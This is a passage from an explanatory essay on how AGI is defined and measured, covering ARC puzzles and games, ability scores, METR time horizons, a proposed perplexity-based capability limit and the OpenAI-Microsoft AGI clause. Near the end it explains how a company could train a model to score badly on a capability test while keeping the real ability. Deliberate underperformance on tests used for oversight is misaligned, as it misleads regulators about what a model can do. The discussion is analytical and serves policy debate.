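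The analogy has a weakness, which Muehlhauser partly admits in a footnote. Driverless car researchers could check their progress without a definition because they had precise measures, such as accident rates, speed, how often a car got stuck and how much of the time it could drive unassisted. Mathematicians could too, because they agreed on which sums were correct long before anyone defined number. Muehlhauser says AI researchers also have many precise measures, but that it is hard to know how much any improvement contributes to AGI.

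AGI researchers have measures, but they don't agree on how those measures relate to the goal. A car that drives itself for 98 per cent of a journey is clearly closer to being a self-driving car than one that manages 50 per cent, even if the last 2 per cent is the hardest. But a program that gets better at chess may be no closer to AGI. Researchers disagree even about a program that improves at a hundred different tasks. Someone who thinks of AGI as doing many tasks well would count this as progress, but Wang might not if the improvement came entirely from training before release and the program then stopped learning.

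Muehlhauser is right that people can work on AGI and discuss it without a precise definition. Imprecision causes more trouble when they have to decide whether AGI has arrived. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reported an argument that the machines Turing envisioned "have finally arrived", and that this is clear "by reasonable standards". Anyone who doubts this will want to know which standards are meant. Muehlhauser would probably not object, because he also said that a term is useless if it carries no information, and went on to look for an operational definition of AGI.

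### How much agreement is there?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that there seemed to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked to define it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, thought this too pessimistic. They gathered 71 definitions, 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, and concluded that many of these, "suitably interpreted", mean the same thing. They found three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it helps the agent succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They built their own definition from these features.

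But although the definitions in their collection share themes, they differ in meaning and don't all classify systems the same way. Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" seems to include a chess engine with a fixed program, while the AI researcher Roger Schank's "getting better over time" excludes it. Wang's definition and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil both mention limited resources, a condition that Legg and Hutter reject. Legg and Hutter say that learning and adaptation are implicit in their definition because an agent needs them to succeed widely. That is a claim about how agents come to succeed, and an agent with all its abilities built in would still score well on their definition without learning anything.

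Researchers who agree on what makes a definition good can still define intelligence differently. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, begins with Carnap's criteria, as Wang did, but wants a definition for comparing people with AI fairly. Chen finds existing definitions too human-centred and unsuitable for empirical comparison, and proposes a new one.

Monett and Lewis (2018) presented early results from a survey of researchers in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They hoped the survey would help create "a unified message" about AI's goal and definition. Wang's definition received the most agreement in the survey, at 58.6 per cent, or about 330 people if all 567 respondents answered the question.

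The 567 people in Monett and Lewis's survey chose to take part. Had they been picked at random from the field, this figure would probably be within about four percentage points of the true one. Lewis's invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, was open to anyone, anonymously if they wished, and recipients were free to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. People who gave their names could have their own definitions considered for the resulting paper. An invitation like this will mostly attract people who already care about definitions, and because it was forwarded, nobody can work out what proportion of those who saw it replied. The survey therefore shows that Wang's definition appeals to a good number of interested people, but not that most AI researchers accept it.

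Agreeing with a definition also doesn't mean preferring it to the others. Someone could accept both Wang's definition and Legg and Hutter's without noticing that they conflict over resources. Even if we take the result at face value, about two in five respondents didn't agree with the most popular definition.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) later surveyed researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asking which of ten criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". They drew up the criteria using Legg and Hutter's collection as a starting point. They recruited people through mailing lists and social media between November 2024 and January 2025, and got 303 complete responses.

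| Criterion | Respondents who considered it relevant |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% |
| Adaptability | 83% |
| Reasoning | 83% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% |
| Planning | 70% |
| Perception | 63% |
| Achieving goals | 55% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% |
| Having a physical environment | 23% |

The choices varied little between research fields or between academia and industry. The high figure for adaptability fits Wang's definition, although the survey described adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, and did not mention his condition that knowledge and resources be scarce. The lower figure for goals is surprising, since goals are central to Legg and Hutter's definition, but the survey's description of that criterion included "optimizing for specific tasks", which may have made it sound narrow.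 Nearly three-quarters of respondents also thought that solving problems in a familiar domain was relevant. A narrow system can do that, though respondents may not have thought it was enough for intelligence.

People who agree on the criteria can still disagree about a particular system. In the same survey, 83 per cent considered reasoning relevant, and 59 per cent said that the language models of the time lacked it. A sizeable group must therefore have thought that reasoning mattered without saying that the models lacked it. Højer and colleagues suggest that researchers hesitate to say definitely what current systems can't do, so not everyone in this group necessarily thought the models could reason. The models have improved much since then, and the same people might answer differently now. Another 86 people began the survey but didn't finish, and many of them left after the questions about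 their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even people interested in intelligence may struggle to say what they mean by it.

### Values built into definitions

Some critics think more research won't produce an agreed definition, because the disagreement is partly about what people value. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, treat intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say it is good in some way. They don't think this is a fault, but they want people who define AGI to be open about it.

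They find such choices in many definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives no weight to unpaid work such as caring for a parent. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, while other definitions leave out physical tasks. Most definitions treat intelligence as a property of one person or machine, although a company or a scientific community can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals, so an agent gets no extra credit for being able to tell whether those goals are worth pursuing.

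Even agreeing on a common language involves such choices. "Levels of AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) offers a scale for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. For instance, a regulator worried about hacking needs to know how well a system can break into computers, even if it can do nothing else. Someone measuring progress towards AGI would care much more about the other things it can do.

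This is a good reason to expect several definitions, but people could still agree on any one of them. People disagree about what counts as good health, yet doctors measure blood pressure in the same way. The critics also argue that shared measures have drawbacks. Once institutions use a ranking of universities to make decisions, universities start changing to suit it, and people stop questioning what it counts.

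The self-driving car illustrates this too. After Muehlhauser wrote, the industry adopted standard levels of automation, which were meant to make communication clearer. Morris and colleagues took them as a model. Critics say the levels also encourage people to treat automation as the natural future of transport. If they are right, the levels gave engineers a common vocabulary but drew attention away from other ideas about transport. A similar scale for AGI could encourage people to see more general systems as the natural next step.

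### Should AGI be the field's common goal?

In a 2025 position paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and ask researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes a trap it calls the illusion of consensus, in which a familiar word makes people think they share a goal when they don't. It also argues that vague concepts encourage bad science. If someone reports an experiment as a step towards AGI, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the claim. This makes it easier to present an open-ended exploration as if it had confirmed a prediction. Another trap is treating a choice of values as purely technical, and the paper gives Legg and Hutter's universal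 intelligence as an example.

They use "goal lottery" for cases where researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, without good reasons for it. For example, researchers win reputation and money by getting top scores on popular benchmarks, even when those scores are poor predictors of how a system will perform in real use. "Generality debt" means relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. Engineers usually test a product under normal operating conditions, but it is hard to define those conditions for a system that its makers advertise as able to do anything. The last trap is the exclusion of people affected by AI, experts from other disciplines and researchers without huge computing budgets, who have little say over the field's goals.

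Some of these problems have little to do with AGI in particular. Researchers chase scores on narrow benchmarks too, and one of the group's examples of exclusion is a narrow AI system, facial recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. Dropping AGI as a goal would not solve these problems, though the group claims only that AGI makes them worse. Generality debt applies most directly to AGI, because someone building a narrow system such as a chess program can't put off deciding what it is for.

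The group recommends that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals much more specifically. It also recommends that the field pursue many goals by many methods and spread computing resources more evenly among them. It wants more disciplines and more of the affected communities to help set those goals.

People who find a common goal useful can answer that better definitions would avoid the traps. Morris and colleagues, for example, separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, which should make an illusion of consensus less likely. In 2012, Adams and colleagues wanted a common framework for comparing results, but they offered their requirements for general intelligence only as "a convenient point of departure for discussion and collaboration". Researchers can revise a shared goal of this kind as they learn more.

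Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but give two reasons to doubt it. Many people value AGI as a goal because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word has become so loaded that careful definitions won't stop companies and campaigners from promising utopia or warning of disaster in its name to gain money and power. The second reason seems stronger, since researchers can define AGI exactly but can't make newspapers or investors use their definition.

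It is unclear whether most researchers treat AGI as their goal. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, only 16.2 per cent said that developing intelligent systems was one of their research goals. However, the respondents came mostly from universities, and the large technology companies have far more computing power, so AGI could dominate the field's spending even if few researchers pursue it.

If the field does want a common goal, the group suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. Few people would object, but this goal is even less specific than AGI. An engineer told to benefit people still has to decide whether to build a better hearing aid or a machine that can do any job. The group answers that there are established ways to find out whether a product meets the needs of its users or patients. Those methods work once someone has chosen a product and the people it is for, so researchers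 would still have to rely mostly on more specific goals to decide what to build.

AGI could also be one of the many goals they call for. General intelligence was an unpopular goal before the AGI community formed, and a shared name helped researchers find one another even though they disagreed about what the name meant.

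## Can a definition measure progress towards general AI?

Researchers who share a goal, even a vague one, need a way to tell whether they are getting closer to it. Most pick a hard task and measure how well machines do it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that this reveals very little about intelligence.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that scores on single tasks have driven much of the progress in AI, and he thinks they are the right measure when the task is all anyone wants from the system. A bank that wants a machine to read cheques only needs to know how many it reads correctly. But developers can raise the score by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, or by training it on as much data as needed, and the system may still be no better at handling anything new.

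Like Wang, Chollet thinks that skill is a fair sign of intelligence in people but not in machines, because people have to learn chess before they can play it well. He concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. He separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, so a method that can learn many games may be intelligent, but the chess-playing program it produces is only its output.

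In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the tasks in a chosen range and over the different courses of training a system might go through.

- Value is the importance that whoever is measuring gives to the task.
- Skill is the level of performance the system has to reach.
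- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system's starting state and the simplest rule for its training examples don't supply.
- Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, again relative to the size of the solution.

Chollet measures the last three by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of environments. Suppose the shortest program that plays a game well is 1,000 bits long, and someone who had a system's starting state would need only 600 more bits to write it. The system's priors for that game are then 0.4.

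One of his examples explains generalisation difficulty. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The rule then fails on −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the answer of the nearer one would get it right. If the simplest rule for the training examples also handles every later case, the task has no generalisation difficulty and adds nothing to the score.

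Suppose two systems reach the required skill on a task whose value and skill are both 1 and whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs twice as much of each and scores 0.5. A chess engine that starts with the whole solution has priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it scores 0. Under this definition, as under Wang's, ability that a system starts with doesn't count.

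As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, and the lengths depend on the reference machine. The choice of machine probably matters less here, because Chollet uses lengths only in ratios, and twenty extra bits hardly change a ratio if the solution is thousands of bits long.

The values remain a matter of judgement, as Chollet says. He wants to measure AI over the range of tasks that matter to people, partly because human intelligence is specialised too. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but do badly at finding the longest one. He wants his definition to give researchers a target and a basis for new tests, and he doesn't present it as the "one true" definition or expect everyone to agree on it.

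### The ARC puzzles

Because it's impractical to measure all of a system's prior knowledge, Chollet built a test that tries to hold prior knowledge and experience constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles that look like items from an IQ test. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" grid in each pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every square correct, in at most three tries. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to move a red shape until it touches a blue one.

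To limit priors, Chollet used only ideas that some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. To limit experience, he gave only a few examples of each rule, wrote most of the puzzles by hand, and kept 200 of the 1,000 secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

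An ARC score, the percentage of puzzles solved, is still a measure of skill and indicates intelligence only as far as those controls work. Chollet admitted that he had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required or shown that a good score predicted success at anything else. He also warned that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He expected a machine with human-level scores to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but compared this hope with Allen Newell's in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities.

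Some machines have done quite well on a test of general intelligence without being general. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small neural network that was trained only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of a public set of the original puzzles, but it can't do any other task.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in 2025. The best entry from the 1,455 teams in that year's contest solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By late December, a startup called Poetiq had reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85 per cent on the hidden puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent, according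 to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and developers build them for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another component inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices rather than a single idea. The score therefore partly reflects the engineering, although the system had not seen the hidden puzzles and still had to work out each rule. By contrast, the program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* contains no neural networks. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

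### From puzzles to games

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, discover what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, also counts the player's actions. This brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because actions are a rough measure of experience.

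At first, the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

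With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games despite having solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

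The gap was still there in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal. Gemini 4 Argon scores lowest of the four with the standard harness, but with the adapter it beats every score in the standard column. Ranking these models requires deciding what counts as the system, which was also the difficulty with an agent that keeps a notebook. ARC Prize reports both scores and thinks a future AGI should need only the standard harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because makers often don't disclose how the parts work and may not be able to separate them. They concede that this is a little like saying a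 person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could complete the games.

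By Chollet's definition, this result matters more than the percentage of games solved. But his formula divides by priors as well as experience, and the number of actions reflects only what happens during the game. A language model also brings to each game what it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, which would probably exclude every large language model. The human players had presumably played other games, so they brought prior knowledge too, but nobody has measured the priors of either group.

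The result also depends on which kind of efficiency one measures. Chollet mentioned energy as an alternative to information, and people are almost certainly still more energy-efficient. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

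ARC Prize has kept its definition and changed only the test, so this isn't the AI effect, though it may look like researchers raising the standard as soon as a machine meets it. A test that the best systems all pass can't separate them. However, scores from different versions don't form a continuous record. Models went from 24 to 91 per cent on one version and from almost nothing to 100 per cent on the next. These figures show which particular gaps between people and machines have closed, but they can't be combined into a measure of overall progress towards AGI.

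### A score out of a hundred

A single score would make progress easier to follow, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistics on which test results correlate. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so a system can't score highly by doing well on only a few.

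| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

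These totals are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show where AI stood at the end of 2026. For example, an agent that saves notes between sessions might well earn some of the ten points for storing memories.

The measure from Hendrycks and colleagues separates narrow from general systems better than most. A system that is perfect at only one of the ten abilities tested scores at most 10 per cent, and Deep Blue would score much less, since chess isn't one of the ten. The scores for each ability also show developers where a model is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and economic value, so the total score doesn't predict how many jobs a machine could take over.

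Some definitions describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Assessors can use the best tests available at the time, and may mark the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two careful assessors could give the same model different scores.

Each ability also has a maximum score. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and a model with that ability gets the same ten points. The cap makes sense for checking whether a machine has the range of an educated adult, but tracking how far machines have gone beyond people requires another measure.

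### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

An AI system could score 50 per cent overall with ten mediocre abilities, or with five perfect ones and five missing. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an ordinary average treats these two kinds of system as equals. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate performance in every essential ability, because a serious weakness in one can hold back the rest. For example, a good reader who forgets each page after turning it will not get much from a novel.

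The geometric mean penalises this kind of imbalance. To calculate it for ten abilities, one multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on five abilities and 10 per cent on the other five:

- arithmetic mean = (5 × 90 + 5 × 10) / 10 = 50
- geometric mean = (90⁵ × 10⁵)^(1/10) = √(90 × 10) = 30

A system that scored 50 on everything would get 50 on both. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes these two:

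M(p) = (the average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives the uneven system above only 18. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent, the total Fourati uses, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent.

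The objection is a good one, but the new numbers are less precise than they look because they depend heavily on the value Fourati substitutes for zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing them with 1 per cent, which is still a very poor score, would give about 40 per cent.

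A deaf historian would get few or no points for auditory processing but could still score about 90 per cent on the ordinary average. The strict geometric mean would be close to zero. Almost everyone would agree that the historian has general intelligence, so general intelligence can't require all ten abilities in the way Fourati's strictest averages imply. People often make up for a weakness, for example by reading lips or keeping a diary, and software can use notes in a similar way. How far one ability can make up for another depends on the system and the task, so we can't settle it in advance by choosing an average.

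Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is realistic because GPT-5 scored between roughly 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But the first figure is an average across ten abilities and the second is a share of puzzles solved, so there is no reason to expect them to match. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the second figure without any change in GPT-5.

### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates performance and breadth separately instead of averaging them into a single number. Performance has six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and breadth is either narrow or general. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "Virtuoso" system at least as well as the 99th percentile. Deep Blue is a Virtuoso narrow system. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging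 AGI", the lowest level of general AI, because it handled a wide range of tasks but not very well by the standards of skilled people.

The scheme rates performance and breadth separately, but it has six levels for performance and only two classes for breadth, so it can't record much progress from narrow to general AI. It also doesn't include a standard set of tasks, so two people could agree on every definition and still place a model at different levels because they tested it on different tasks.

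The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 is meant to fill part of this gap. It compares a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties and reports a result for each instead of a total. Eight of the faculties are basic ones, such as attention, learning and metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed isn't one of the ten because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure it as well. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of the total score.

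A profile gives a reader more information than an average. If a system outperforms 99 per cent of people on reasoning but only 5 per cent on learning, a hospital can see why the system might do well on its first day and never improve. The framework also has stricter rules for testing. The tasks should be secret, an independent group should check the results, and people should take the same tests under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people.

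But they profiled only three hypothetical systems and presented no results for real ones, because good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition largely didn't exist yet, and many existing tests were public. They were working with academics to build new ones. The framework remains a plan for measuring progress until researchers have used such tests on real systems.

### Comparing without a common scale

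All these proposals assume that intelligence can be measured. Wang thinks comparison is more basic than measurement, and that things can be comparable without being measurable. A scratch test, for example, shows which of two minerals is harder, but not how much harder. With intelligence, even the ordering may be incomplete, because one system may be better than another in some environments and worse in others, with no natural unit for weighing the differences.

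GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so it would come out ahead under any positive weights. The claim that GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI is much weaker, because that figure depends on the weights. If mathematics counted for 20 points, reading and writing together for another 20, and speed and memory storage for none, GPT-5 would score 74.

Wang ranks systems instead of placing them on a scale. If a system is more intelligent than 80 per cent of the systems that people have compared it with, its "IQ" is 80. This number can change even if the system stays the same. Suppose it beats 80 out of 100 systems, and then companies release 100 better ones. It now beats 80 out of 200, and its IQ falls to 40. Wang accepts that such a figure is temporary. It would show which systems are ahead, but not whether the whole field had progressed.

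He also thinks that comparisons make sense only between systems whose designers had similar ideas of intelligence. Under his definition, testers should look at how a system's performance changes with experience, which a single score can't show. He says Chollet's definition overlaps with his, but he considers ARC unsuitable for NARS because the puzzles depend heavily on vision. The later games at least record how a player improves with experience, though they still use pictures.

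Teams that define intelligence differently can still compare their systems' skill, for example by giving them the same translation test. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems may only need to compare their skill.

### Measuring without defining intelligence

If measuring skill is enough, researchers may not need a definition of intelligence to measure progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

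Hours are a natural unit, unlike points for auditory processing, and the scale continues past human performance. METR also didn't have to settle whether a model with fixed weights can be intelligent. It had to define a task, success and a skilled person, but people can agree on those definitions much more easily.

A time horizon still depends on the choice of tasks. A pocket calculator can do a page of long divisions that would take a skilled person all day, so its time horizon for arithmetic is very long. METR's figures are interesting because programming is useful and varied, and because software skills help people build further AI. But a model that could only write software would get the same time horizon as an equally good programmer that could also teach history. The measure tracks progress within a domain, and anyone who calls this progress towards AGI has to show that other abilities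 are rising too.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities without relying on a definition of intelligence. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring AI's ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

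Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to the words that actually came next. If a model assigned the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. The calculation is exact and takes little compute, and it doesn't require anyone to choose ten abilities or decide what a well-educated adult can do.

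On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he criticised the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because that training can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

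The ARC games support his first point. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when testers changed the software around the model. Changing that software does not alter the model's predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity would not have detected the improvement.

A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look weaker. Developers normally want high scores, and Chollet designed ARC to stop them from raising scores with extra training data or built-in knowledge. Under a limit, a company could train a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its ability to write software intact. A regulator would first have to say which capability the limit is meant to control, then find a test on which a company can't worsen a model's score without also reducing that capability.

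## What happens when contracts and forecasts depend on a definition of AGI?

A contract or forecast that refers to AGI needs a threshold, as does a limit on AI's abilities. If a licence ends when AGI arrives, the two companies that signed it must be able to tell whether it has ended. If a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, someone must be able to check in 2040 whether AGI has arrived.

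Research definitions often lack a suitable threshold. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives every agent a score, but no particular score marks the start of general intelligence. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency has no such threshold either. Wang's definition does separate intelligent systems from others, but a system that can do almost nothing could count as intelligent under it, and no company would agree to lose a valuable licence over such a system.

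### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter only had to explain the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. A mission statement can have a vague threshold because nobody gains or loses money when a system crosses it.

The charter's threshold is vague in at least two ways. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that company definitions of this kind could refer to the best human at each task, an average one or one picked at random. "Most" is also unclear, because it could be measured by jobs or by wages. Suppose an economy has 60 jobs that pay £20,000 each and 40 that pay £60,000, and machines can do only the first group. They can do 60 per cent of the jobs, but those jobs account for only a third of the wages. Ben Mann, a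 co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, removes this second ambiguity in his test for "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI. An AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without realising it is a machine, and the threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money.

The vagueness began to matter commercially in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. To help pay for computing power, OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. As VentureBeat later reported, the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover any system that qualified.

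Microsoft benefited from a high bar for AGI, because a low one could have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself. According to Fortune (2025), people saw OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. But Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, and OpenAI would presumably have hesitated to cut off a partner whose money it still needed.

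Other people could use the threshold too. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI, which would have put them outside Microsoft's licence. The case ended in May 2026 without settling whether the models were AGI, because Musk had brought his claims too late (Fortune, 2026).

### The $100 billion condition

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a more concrete test: OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Simon Willison quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

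According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies' definition added a $100 billion profit condition to wording much like the charter's. A system would have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn that profit, so OpenAI couldn't have met the definition just by selling enough advertising.

The condition made the threshold for AGI harder to meet, which helped Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. The condition makes little sense as an account of intelligence, since a price war with a rival could stop a system from qualifying without changing what the system can do. It makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights at least until the technology could earn enough to pay them in full.

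It was also less exact than a sum of money suggests. Accountants can add up past profits, but the reported wording concerned the *ability* to make profits, and two companies with opposite interests could easily disagree about future earnings. Fletcher and Khan add that it is unclear what it means for an AI system to "generate" a profit. If the test simply counts income and costs from OpenAI's products, they argue, it only gives Microsoft a limited time to benefit, perhaps ten years.

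### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced made several things depend on AGI:

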